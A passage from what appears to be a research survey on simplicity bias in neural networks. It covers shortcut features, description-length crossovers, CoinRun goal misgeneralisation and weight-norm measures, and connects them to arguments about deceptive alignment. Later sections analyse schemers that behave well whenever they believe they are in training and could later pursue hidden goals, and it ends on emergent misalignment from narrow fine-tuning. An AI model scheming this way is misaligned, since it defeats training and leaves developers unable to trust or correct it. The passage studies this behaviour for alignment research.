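Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied larger models of the CLIP family, which match images with text. They strengthened the bias by smoothing the activation functions, or by a similar adjustment in models without ReLU. The measure of rises and falls barely changed, and for one model it stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 at every setting. They therefore proposed another measure, which compares a model's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image with its sensitivity to fine detail. For the same model, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

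They preferred the new measure partly because it rose when they applied methods that were supposed to strengthen the bias. That assumes the methods work, so it is weak evidence that the measure tracks simplicity in general. The effects on accuracy don't depend on this assumption. With moderately smoother activations, the same model's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of it rose from 90.7 to 92.1 per cent. But its accuracy under one standard attack, which makes small changes to images to fool the model, fell from 41.2 to 26.6 per cent. The best setting for photographs from wildlife cameras was closer to the original, so the best strength for the bias varies even among image tasks.

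### One list of answers, many algorithms

In all these experiments, a function is a network's behaviour on a set of inputs. The 7-bit experiments cover every possible input, of which there are only 128. The comparison between SGD and random sampling used 100 test images, so networks that agreed on those images counted as the same function even if they disagreed on others. The networks were mostly small classifiers, and nobody identified a goal inside them whose complexity could be measured.

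P(f) also doesn't distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function. Adding hours on a clock and looking up the answers in a table produce the same list of outputs, so they get the same complexity score. P(f) adds up the probabilities of all the parameter settings that give that list, so we can't infer from a high value which algorithm most of them use. A schemer and an honest model that give identical answers to every question on the list also count as one function, so measuring P(f) more precisely would not separate them.

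## Which of several fitting rules a network learns

The important choice for alignment is between rules that agree on the training examples but disagree on inputs that training did not cover. Researchers can study this choice in ordinary networks by constructing training data that two such rules both fit, then testing which rule a network uses.

### Shortcut features

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so the network could label most of them correctly from the background alone. The background is a *shortcut feature*, a property that predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere.

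In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a data set around this example by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95 per cent of each kind of bird in the training images appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network fitted every training image and scored 97.3 per cent on new images with the same mix, but it scored only 60.0 per cent on the combination of bird and background, out of four, where it did worst.

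The network had fitted the exceptions in training, so it must have used more than the background. It may have memorised many of them. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder, accuracy on the worst combination fell to 35.7 per cent in training and 21.3 per cent on new images. Average accuracy on new images was still 95.7 per cent, so the average hardly showed the problem.

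Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the competition between features easier to measure. They counted the fewest straight pieces needed for a boundary that separates two classes as well as possible using one feature alone. The fewer the pieces, the simpler the feature. In one of their data sets, each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck, so either half identifies the class. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the photographs between images didn't change their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced them to guessing. One of these networks scored 95.4 per cent when it had only the photographs to learn from, so it was able to use them.

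The networks sometimes relied on the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In another test, the simple feature could predict the label 95 per cent of the time, and several complex features could each predict it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and misclassified about 5 per cent of new examples. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks of the same kind learned the complex ones and made no errors.

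Neither combining the answers of several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed examples solved the problem. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reported a spectral method that gets networks to use the photographs. So the extreme bias that Shah and colleagues found comes from the usual training methods, not from a fixed limit of the networks.

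### When a longer rule pays for itself

Whether a network keeps to a shortcut may depend on how much data it has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the network as if it chose the rule that gives the shortest two-part description of the training labels. The expected cost of a rule p is then

cost(p) = L(p) + N × e(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and e(p) is the excess error. The excess error is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule needs compared with the best possible predictions. This is minimum description length again, but Marty and colleagues use it to work out how the cheapest rule changes as N grows.

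Suppose a shortcut s is shorter than a robust rule r but predicts less well. The two rules cost the same when L(s) + N e(s) = L(r) + N e(r). Solving for N gives the crossover:

N* = (L(r) − L(s)) / (e(s) − e(r)).

The robust rule gives a shorter total description than the shortcut only when there are more than N* examples. If the robust rule is 3,000 bits longer and saves 0.1 bits per example, N* is 30,000.

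The table uses invented numbers. The shortcut takes 500 bits and has an excess error of 0.15 bits per example. The robust rule takes 3,500 bits and has an excess error of 0.05 bits per example. A third rule takes 13,500 bits and has no excess error because it uses every clue in the training data, including clues that will fail elsewhere.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Fragile rule | Cheapest |
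|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 bits | 4,000 bits | 13,500 bits | Shortcut |
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 13,500 | Shortcut and robust rule tie |
| 100,000 | 15,500 | 8,500 | 13,500 | Robust rule |
| 200,000 | 30,500 | 13,500 | 13,500 | Robust and fragile rules tie |
| 1,000,000 | 150,500 | 53,500 | 13,500 | Fragile rule |

In this example the learner picks the robust rule only if it has between 30,000 and 200,000 examples. With less data it uses the shortcut, and with more it switches to a rule that fits the training data better but will fail when conditions change.

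### Measuring length by speed of learning

To test this account, Marty and colleagues needed to measure the length of each rule. Counting the bits needed to write out a network's weights gives absurdly large answers. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, note that the 60,000 training labels of MNIST take 199,000 bits to write out without a model, while the weights of one network that predicts them take more than 8.6 million bits.

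A prequential code avoids sending the weights. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the images and the same training program, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first few labels without compressing them. Both of them train a network on these labels and use its predictions to encode the next batch, so labels that the network considered probable take few bits. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

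L_preq = the sum of −log₂ p_i(y_i | x_i) over all examples i,

where x_i is the image, y_i its label, and p_i the network trained on the examples before it. At the end, Bob has all the labels and can train the same final network as Alice. Blier and Ollivier sent the MNIST labels this way in about 4,100 bits, using a network that scored 99.5 per cent on new digits.

This total includes the bits for both the labels and the rule. Marty and colleagues estimate the rule's share by subtracting the bits that the labels would take if Alice and Bob had the final network from the start. On a graph of bits per label against the number of training examples, this share is the area between the curve and its final level. For example, suppose a learner needs 1 bit per label for the first 2,000 examples, because it is guessing, and 0.2 bits per label after that. The estimated length of the rule is then 2,000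 × (1 − 0.2) = 1,600 bits.

"Simple" here means that this particular learner picks up the rule from few examples, which can be very different from the rule having a short program. Suppose the label is the parity of 9 particular bits out of 18 (whether an odd number of those 9 are 1). Specifying which 9 bits matter takes less than 16 bits. But in *Sometimes less is more*, a transformer (the kind of network used in language models) trained on 2,400 examples of this rule scored 53.7 per cent on new ones. If it was still close to guessing after 2,400 examples, the rule's prequential length is at least about 2,400 bits.

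The subtraction is only an estimate. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which uses the same method, calls it useful but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has since given it firmer support by proving that if the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. But the code for the weights in this theorem comes from the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces, so the description length still depends on the learner.

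This measure also helps to explain why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the more reliable features. The simple feature gave no information about one example in ten, so its excess error was about 0.1 bits per example. Suppose, for illustration, that a network has to guess at 20,000 labels before it learns the complex rule. That rule is then about 20,000 bits long, and if the simple rule's length is negligible, the crossover comes at 200,000 examples. A data set can therefore be large enough for a network to learn the complex rule when no other rule is available, but far too small for the network to learn it instead of the simple one. This may have happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment, but testing the explanation would require repeating the experiment with much more data.

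### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on coloured handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as below 5 or at least 5. Each image belonged to one of two hidden groups. In one group, images labelled low were green and those labelled high were red, and in the other group the colours were reversed. Some versions also had a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels down the right-hand edge, drawn from a separate bank of patterns for each group. A network that had memorised the banks could use the watermark to identify an image's group, and then use the colour to determine its label.

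They used this design to create two kinds of competition:

- *Shortcut against robust rule.* Three quarters of the images belonged to one group, so colour alone predicted the label 75 per cent of the time. The shape of the digit predicted it perfectly but was harder to learn.
- *Robust rule against fragile rule.* The groups were equally large, so colour alone was useless. The researchers gave 15 per cent of the images the wrong label, which limited the digit's shape to 85 per cent accuracy. Colour and watermark together predicted every label, wrong ones included, but only for a learner that had memorised 100 patterns.

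A colour rule that is right 75 per cent of the time needs 0.81 bits per label, so a learner that reads digits perfectly can save up to that much by switching from colour to shape. A digit rule that is right 85 per cent of the time needs 0.61 bits per label, so switching from the digit to the watermark saves at most that much.

To estimate the length of each rule, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data with every feature but one shuffled. They used these estimates to predict a crossover for each version of the task. They then trained networks on data sets of different sizes with no features shuffled. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

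In the first competition, networks relied on colour when trained on little data and switched to the digit as the data set grew. In the second, they relied on the digit at intermediate sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones. Making the colour less reliable caused the first switch to happen with less data, and enlarging the banks of watermarks caused the second to happen with more. Across all the versions, the predicted and observed data set sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

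The predictions and the observations both come from training the same kind of network. The predictions are based on how quickly a network learns each feature alone, and the observations show which feature it uses when more than one fits the data. The close match is still informative, because a network could instead have learned the easiest feature and kept using it however much data it was given. But the match is not evidence that networks tend to learn rules that are short in an independent language such as Python.

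The tests were also small, because measuring a prequential length means training many networks from scratch. Marty and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their theory compares rules that use completely separate features and predicts a sudden switch between them, but the networks changed gradually and used a mixture near the crossover.

### More data can move a network either way

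A simplicity bias therefore hurts when the simpler rule is the shortcut, and the remedy is more data. When the simpler rule is the robust one, the bias helps by keeping the network from using complicated clues that will fail elsewhere, and more data from the same source can make the network less robust.

The optimiser also affects which rule a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* describes an experiment with handwritten digits and an extra pixel that acted as a shortcut. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than Muon because it concentrated on the stronger pattern, the digit. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel and did worse than Muon, which learned both patterns at the same time.

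*Sometimes less is more* tests how the amount of data affects which parity rule a network learns. In one set of experiments, the input contained two such rules, and the researcher varied the length and reliability of one. With at least 80,000 examples, both transformers and plain networks used the better rule in every case, as expected under the crossover account.

Other results from the same work don't fit the account so well. In another experiment, the input contained five short rules, each right 60 per cent of the time, and one longer rule that was always right. When the reliable rule was complex enough, the transformers failed to learn it even from an unlimited supply of new examples. They trained for only 100,000 steps, so they may have needed longer. With a single rule and a fixed number of steps, a transformer trained on 80,000 examples could also do worse than one trained on 8,000,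 because the greater variety slowed its learning. In the 18-bit case above, accuracy fell from 75.7 to 50.1 per cent, but it reached 100 per cent when the number of steps grew with the data. The crossover formula assumes that training finds the optimal rule, but these networks sometimes ran out of steps first.

### An agent that runs past the coin

The coin-collecting agent that Hubinger mentions, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), shows a similar failure in a system that acts. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the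 end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The wrong goal is harder to identify. The agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall behind the coin's usual position. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin hardly affected them. So the part that chose the moves and the part that evaluated positions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

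The agent may not have ignored the coin completely, since it missed the coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, found a similar small advantage of 3.63 per cent in a standard agent, but suggests that the agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues define a goal by what the agent appears to pursue, and they say their experiments do not show an agent searching internally for ways to reach a goal.

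Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the last 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Many strange policies would fit the extra levels without amounting to "get the coin", but training didn't produce them.

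The crossover formula applies to labels, not rewards, but by analogy it suggests why a few exceptions might be enough. A rule that is right 98 per cent of the time needs about 0.14 bits per label to encode its errors. A perfect rule that is 3,000 bits longer would therefore give a shorter total description after about 21,000 examples.

Developers can also give the rare cases more weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training on random grid-worlds, which rewards good average performance, with methods that concentrate on levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. Agents trained by these methods pursued the wrong goal in new levels less often than agents trained in the ordinary way. Sagawa and colleagues got a similar result with images of birds. When they trained for accuracy on the combination of bird and background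 that the network classified worst, and kept the strong penalty on weights, accuracy on that combination rose from 21.3 to 84.6 per cent. But their method requires somebody to know the shortcut in advance and label the groups accordingly.

### When the data never separate the rules

The more reliable a shortcut is, the more examples it takes to reach the crossover. If the shortcut fails only once in a thousand examples, a perfect rule that is 3,000 bits longer needs about 260,000 examples before it gives the shorter total description. If the shortcut never fails in training, neither rule makes errors and there is no crossover. The shortcut's description stays 3,000 bits shorter however many examples of the same kind the developers add, and the learner's bias alone decides between the two rules. The shortcut never failed in the original CoinRun levels. Langosco and colleagues conclude that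 in such cases goal misgeneralisation is unavoidable if the bias doesn't match what the designers intended.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond, and tested each one on 276 pairs of objects. Here, shape generally counted for more than colour. The two studies used different mazes and objects, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once.

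The bias also depended on what an agent had already learned. Most of Brown and Young's agents trained on one object and then on another, and they still valued features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents relied on it more and learned much less about what was new in the second object. Description length, when measured relative to the learner, can also depend on earlier learning. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data could make a robust rule shorter for a network, so that the network adopts it with fewer examples.

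The same limit applies to a schemer and an honest model. Examples on which the two behave differently could change which one training favours, as the randomly placed coins did for the agent's goal. But a schemer behaves well whenever it believes it is in training, so its developers may be unable to produce such examples.

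## When the measures agree and when they reverse a ranking

Evidence about one measure of simplicity carries over to another only if both measures rank solutions in much the same order. They often don't, even for small functions. The table compares three yes-or-no functions of 20 bits. Parity gives yes if an odd number of the bits are 1. The list gives yes for 100 arbitrary inputs and no for all others. The third function is computed by a 500-bit program that has to search for a very long time, like the earlier one that ranked as less simple than a lookup table when running time was heavily penalized. The last column counts the terms in the shortest formula of a fixed shape, such as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", which has two terms.

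| Function | Program length in bits | Logic gates | Terms in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Perhaps 100 | 76 | 524,288 |
| List of 100 inputs | About 1,500 | About 2,000 | About 100 |
| Result of a long search | 500 | Up to about 52,000 | Up to 524,288 |

If the search has no shortcut, its function needs close to 52,000 gates, so it is simpler than the list by program length but far more complex by gate count. Parity is simple by both measures, but no 20-bit function needs a longer formula of this shape than parity does.

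### Weight norm and program length

Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each update and so favours networks with small weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proved that for one kind of network, the looped transformer, this preference is closely related to program length. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers as many times as the computation requires, and its working memory grows by one position each time. It can run any program, which a network that makes a single pass cannot.

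Every weight in the network is a whole multiple of a small fixed step δ. The norm adds up |w|^p over all the weights w, where p is 2 for the usual sum of squares. Measured in units of δ^p, so that the smallest non-zero weight counts as one, the smallest norm N(f) of any such network that computes a function f satisfies

N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

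The proof turns a network into a program by listing the network's non-zero weights. Each contributes at least one unit to the norm, so a network with norm N has at most N of them. Stating the position of each takes about log₂ N bits, for a total of about N log₂ N. To turn a program into a network, the proof stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries of a large weight matrix. A small circuit reads the pattern back, and the looped network runs the result as a program. The logarithm arises because each non-zero weight could have been in many other positions, so its position encodes roughly log₂ K bits.

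K/log₂ K rises with K, so the two measures agree in the limit about which of two functions is simpler, provided that one program is longer by a fixed percentage. A program of a million bits is still far from that limit. The formula gives about 50,000 units for it, but Musat's construction would store it in a matrix of about 2,500 rows and columns with roughly 375,000 non-zero entries, more than seven times the formula's figure. A construction with fewer non-zero entries might exist, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

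Carlsmith's saving of at most 50 bits is much too small for a result of this kind to show which of two functions has the lower minimum norm. Shortening a program of about a million bits by 50 bits changes the formula's value by only 2.3 units, or 0.005 per cent.

The result also affects how much a saved bit is worth. Musat shows that minimising the training loss plus a penalty on the norm compresses the data about as well, in the limit, as choosing the shortest program-based description, if the penalty has the right strength. For a description of a million bits, the right strength is about 20 bits per unit of norm. This strength depends only on the logarithm of the description's length, so a rough estimate of the length is good enough. If the penalty were one bit per unit, a program 50 bits shorter would improve the total by only 2.3 bits, by the formula above. That corresponds to odds of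 about 5 to 1, compared with a quadrillion to one under the universal prior.

### From the best network to the ones that training finds

All of this concerns the global optimum, the best solution among all possible settings of the weights. Musat doesn't analyse how training moves through those settings, so the theorem doesn't establish whether SGD with weight decay gets near the optimum.

The theorem doesn't extend easily to random weights either. Suppose someone draws the weights of wider and wider looped networks independently at random. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce any output. If it grows without limit, the chance of a small norm falls to zero. Musat leaves open whether networks in the second case might still favour short programs in some other way.

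The number of functions also grows too quickly for any prior that divides a function's probability by a fixed factor for each unit of norm. About 2^(N log₂ N) functions have a norm of up to N, so to keep pace the factor would have to be about 2^10 at a norm of 1,000 and about 2^20 at a norm of a million. The tanh networks with a weak simplicity bias overfitted for a similar reason. This argument doesn't contradict the experiments in which small random networks favoured simple functions, because those networks had a fixed size and no loop.

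### Networks that correspond to circuits

Most networks don't loop, and for them the number of gates is a more natural measure. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) defines a complexity measure R for the parameters of residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to the numbers it receives. R counts each weight roughly by its size multiplied by its effect on the output. A large weight that hardly affects the output adds little to R, unlike to the plain weight norm.

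One can remove all but about R²/ε² of the connections in such a network without changing its output by more than ε, so if R is small, a small circuit can approximate the network. Conversely, one can turn any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into a network by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign.

Converting a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so minimising R could lead to a function that needs a million gates when one with a thousand would have fitted the data. R also depends on smoothness. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 takes very few gates to compute, but no ResNet with a bounded R can approximate it to arbitrary accuracy. This fits the finding that ReLU networks were slow to learn addition on a clock, where the output keeps jumping back to 0.

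Jacot mainly hopes to explain training. His theorem applies to tasks where halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. For these tasks, the average of many functions is not much harder to approximate than the functions themselves. This property, called convexity, often makes it easier to prove that step-by-step improvement reaches a good solution. From published error curves for language models, he infers that halving their error would take about 2^18, or 262,000, times as many gates, far above the theorem's threshold of four. He has not yet proved that gradient descent finds small circuits, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that it is unclear whether practical optimisers minimise his measure.

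Musat cites a similar result by Mingard and others for two-layer networks whose weights can each take only three values. For these networks, the matching measure is the size of a formula like those in the table. The table's three columns therefore correspond roughly to looped, deep and two-layer networks, and the claim that networks prefer simple functions may mean something different for each.

This partly answers Belrose's objection that program length is irrelevant to neural networks. Circuit size is the better guide for a single pass. But researchers have proved that transformers can run any program if they write out their reasoning, and Musat expects his theorem to hold for most looped designs that can run any program. Program length may therefore matter more for a schemer that reasons in text than for one that must do all its reasoning in one pass.

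### The volume around a solution

Musat and Jacot both look for the simplest network that computes or approximates a function. Singular learning theory instead describes the surroundings of one particular solution. Take a trained network with parameters w*, and consider all nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

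The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proposed as a measure of complexity. A low coefficient means that many of the parameter settings around a solution perform nearly as well as the solution. The number m makes a smaller correction.

Suppose a model has two parameters. If the loss rises in every direction, like the sides of a bowl, λ is 1, and making the tolerance 100 times stricter divides the volume by 100. If one parameter has no effect, the bowl becomes a valley, λ is ½, and the same change divides the volume by only 10. For a bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2, so 2λ is a kind of effective number of parameters. In neural networks, 2λ can be much smaller than the actual number of parameters.

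Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved a link between this coefficient and minimum description length. They describe a two-part code that gives a shorter codeword to a hypothesis if it occupies more parameter volume. For n examples, the code exceeds the ideal length by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded. In an ordinary statistical model, where λ is d/2 and m is 1, this gives the familiar ½ log n for each parameter. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent their true distribution exactly.

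A solution with a higher coefficient can still be preferable if its loss is lower. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers. One solution has a coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.069. Another constrains three more parameters and has a coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. If solutions are ranked by n times the loss plus λ log n, where n is the number of examples, λ is the coefficient and the logarithm is natural, the first has the lower total up to about 450 examples and the second has the lower total after that. The crossover between a shortcut and a more accurate rule works in the same way.

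Urdshals and colleagues also tested the link on Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. They rounded each copy's weights to a limited number of levels and found the fewest levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. In models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, copies with a higher estimated coefficient needed more levels. The relationship was close to linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98).

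That figure overstates how well the experiment confirms the theory. The informal derivation predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the results section describes a straight line for the number of levels itself. The fits also leave out some of the copies, and both quantities rose during training, so they would have correlated with many other things that rose too. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, and the estimates are sensitive to the settings of the estimation method. Still, the result is one of the few comparisons between a theoretical measure of simplicity and a practical one in real language models.

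The link between the coefficient and program length is looser. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) treats programs as points in a continuous space and sketches how their length relates to a coefficient of this type. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) finds that the coefficient also reflects a program's internal structure. If a program corrects errors while it runs, its coefficient has an upper limit. Error correction usually makes a program longer, but it also reduces the harm from small disturbances. A longer program could therefore have a lower coefficient than a shorter one that does the same job.

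### Whether any measure is the right one

Preferring one of these measures would be easier to defend if that measure had some special authority. Sterkenburg denies that the universal prior has it. He starts from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by adding, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A short program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Every predictor that a computer can run therefore fails on some computable pattern, and the universal prior avoids this only because no computer can run it.

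He also questions whether the universal prior is really about short programs. One can construct the same family of priors by feeding a computer random bits from a fair coin, by feeding it bits from many other random sources, or by mixing predictors with any computable set of weights. Only the first construction directly expresses a preference for short descriptions. Any runnable predictor also counts as an approximation to the universal prior for some choice of computer, so calling a neural network an approximation means little.

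Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no measure of simplicity is absolute, but they think universal induction can work without one. They propose judging a predictor by its *accessibility*, meaning how short a pointer to it is for a learner who already has certain information. They formalize this by giving the universal computer a read-only store q that contains everything the learner can consult. If q contains a Python interpreter, for example, a short command can invoke it, so the choice of programming language matters much less.

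They prove a limit on how much worse the universal prior with access to q can do than another predictor on any data x. The difference in total error is at most the information about x that the other predictor's code contains and q lacks, plus a constant. The other predictor can therefore do much better only if its code already contains part of the answer, such as next year's sports results. They add that having more information doesn't make everything accessible. The Library of Babel holds every possible 410-page book, but directions to a particular book would be about as long as its text.

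The two sides are closer than they appear. The proof by Ebtekar and colleagues relies on leaving no predictor out, the property that Sterkenburg credits for the universal prior's success. It guarantees that no realistic alternative will predict much better than their ideal learner, but not that the learner will predict well. Their learner is also uncomputable, so Putnam's argument still applies to any system that approximates it.

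A guarantee in Musat's work illustrates Sterkenburg's point. If a looped network with norm N fits n training examples perfectly, its error rate on new examples is probably below about N log₂ N divided by n. But this bound follows from a standard theorem that holds for any code fixed before the data arrive, however complicated the functions it favours.

The accessibility proposal is useful for the alignment arguments mainly because it requires people to say what is in q. For deceptive alignment, q would contain the concepts that the network has learned by a given stage of training, so the simplest goal could change as training goes on. For an observer trying to infer someone's values, q would contain what the observer already believes about people. If those beliefs included examples of what wanting something looks like, the sensible account of a person might be slightly shorter than its negation,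 which would need the extra instruction "the opposite". But the normative assumptions would then be part of q, so accessibility would make them explicit but would not remove the need for them.

### A goal with a length of its own

The remaining conflicts are between the alignment arguments themselves. The following claims are inferences from comparing those arguments, and the arguments' proponents have not proved them.

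Hubinger's case for schemers treats the goal as a separate part of the model and compares the lengths of different goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-reward pair has nearly the same form, with the world model and optimiser together corresponding to the planner. But their theorems show that neither behaviour nor any large difference in length identifies the sensible division into planner and reward.

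Suppose a delivery robot's program is 1,000 bits long. We can divide it into a 900-bit planner and a 100-bit goal of delivering parcels. We can also count all 1,000 bits as a planner that delivers parcels whatever its goal is, and give the robot a goal that values everything equally, which takes almost no bits to state. The program and its total length are the same either way, but the goal shrinks from 100 bits to nearly zero. Similarly, a schemer's goal could be 50 bits shorter than an honest model's under one way of dividing their programs, but the same length or longer under another.

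The two claims are strictly compatible. Hubinger makes an assumption about the internal structure of a future model, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann prove a limit on what an observer can infer from behaviour. A network could contain a separate goal even if nobody could identify it from outside. The claims do conflict for anyone who concludes from a model's purposeful behaviour that it must store a goal separately, and then uses the length of that goal to predict what training will produce, because purposeful behaviour isn't evidence for that structure.

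Comparing the lengths of whole models would avoid the problem, because it doesn't require a model to have a separate goal. But it gives up Hubinger's assumption that everything except the goal is equally long, which made the comparison manageable.

Researchers could look inside the network for a part that, when changed, makes the model pursue a different goal just as skilfully. If changing the same part had this effect across many tasks, it would be reasonable to say that the network stores its goal there, and to ask how many bits it takes to put one goal there instead of another.

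Such a test would be more useful for predicting schemers than for learning human values. Describing a network as maximising a reward or minimising a penalty makes no difference to predicting what training favours, because the stored content takes up about the same space either way. But an assistant that serves people has to know whether they are seeking an outcome or avoiding it, and Armstrong argues that this can't be determined even from their full algorithm.

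Nobody yet knows how many trained networks would pass. The CoinRun agent apparently would not, because different parts of it had learned different substitutes for the coin. Each of Méloux and colleagues' tiny XOR networks had thousands of possible explanations, so researchers might also find several candidate goals in one network. The clash therefore disappears only for networks in which somebody has found a separable goal, but the general argument for schemers assumes there will be one in networks that don't exist yet.

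### The same answers for different reasons

A second conflict arises when people use the bias toward simple functions as evidence about schemers, which behave like honest models in training.

One could repeat the experiments on 7-bit functions, with 120 of the 128 inputs standing for training and the other 8 for later use. For any behaviour on the 120 training inputs, 2^8 = 256 functions match it and differ only on the other 8. Counting how often random networks compute each function would give some idea of how likely good behaviour in training is to continue. This is relevant to schemers that eventually misbehave, but not to a schemer that never finds a good opportunity to act on its goal, because it computes the same function as an honest model.

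A bias toward simple functions could even favour a schemer. Musat's smallest norm is the minimum over all networks that compute a function, whatever algorithm they use. If the simplest way to behave well were to have a short goal and work out that good behaviour serves it, the low norm of good behaviour would come from a schemer's algorithm. Hubinger argues that this might be so. Evidence that training favours simple behaviour therefore can't refute him unless it also shows which algorithm produces that behaviour.

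The simplicity bias counts against a schemer only because of the inputs on which it would act differently from an honest model. Even then, the schemer's function may be no more complex than the honest one, because its program doesn't have to spell out the turn to bad behaviour. The same is true of the malign programs in Xu's argument. The comparison again depends on the lengths of the two programs.

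The local learning coefficient is more promising in this respect because it is measured at a particular setting of the parameters. Urdshals and colleagues point out that a network can reach the same loss by memorising its data or by finding a general solution, and that a measure of complexity should distinguish the two. In principle, the coefficient might also distinguish a schemer from an honest model. But it depends only on the loss on the training distribution, so the region around an honest network could include settings that behave badly later. To test the idea, researchers would also need examples of both kinds of model and an independent way to tell them apart.

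The table lists the main pairs of measures and what is known about how they relate.

| Pair | How they relate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Program length and weight norm | The smallest norm grows as K/log₂ K in looped transformers with fixed-precision weights | Proved in the limit, for the best possible network |
| Circuit size and a weighted measure of ResNet parameters | Each limits the other, up to a square and a condition on smoothness | Proved; that training minimises the measure is assumed |
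| Program length and circuit size | A short program that runs for a long time can need a very large circuit | In conflict for such programs |
| Description length and the local learning coefficient | The excess length of a two-part code grows as λ log n | Proved for data the model can represent; related measurements in language models |
| Program length and the local learning coefficient | Error correction can limit the coefficient while making the program longer | Partly proved; can conflict |
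| Compressed length of a function's outputs and its frequency in random networks | Common functions compress well | Measured in small networks |
| Program length and speed of learning | Parity has a short program, but networks learn it slowly | In conflict for parity |
| Length of an explanation and how well people understand it | Equally short descriptions can differ greatly in readability | Assumed, with some evidence against |
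| Simplicity of a function and simplicity of a goal | Networks with different goals can compute the same function | Assumed |
| Length of a goal and the shortest account of behaviour | Behaviour and total length do not determine where the planner ends and the goal begins | In conflict, unless evidence from inside the network identifies a separate goal |

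## Evidence on which motives training selects in language models

One argument for expecting deceptive alignment is that training will favour schemers partly because their goals are simple. To test this, experimenters would need two motives that earn the same reward in training, because otherwise the difference in reward could explain why training favoured one of them. They would also need to choose a measure of simplicity beforehand, because otherwise they could call whichever motive won the simple one. Finally, they would need to record which motive the trained model has. The closest studies each fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

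### From narrow bad advice to general harm

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers first found the effect by accident, in models trained to write insecure code. Others then produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

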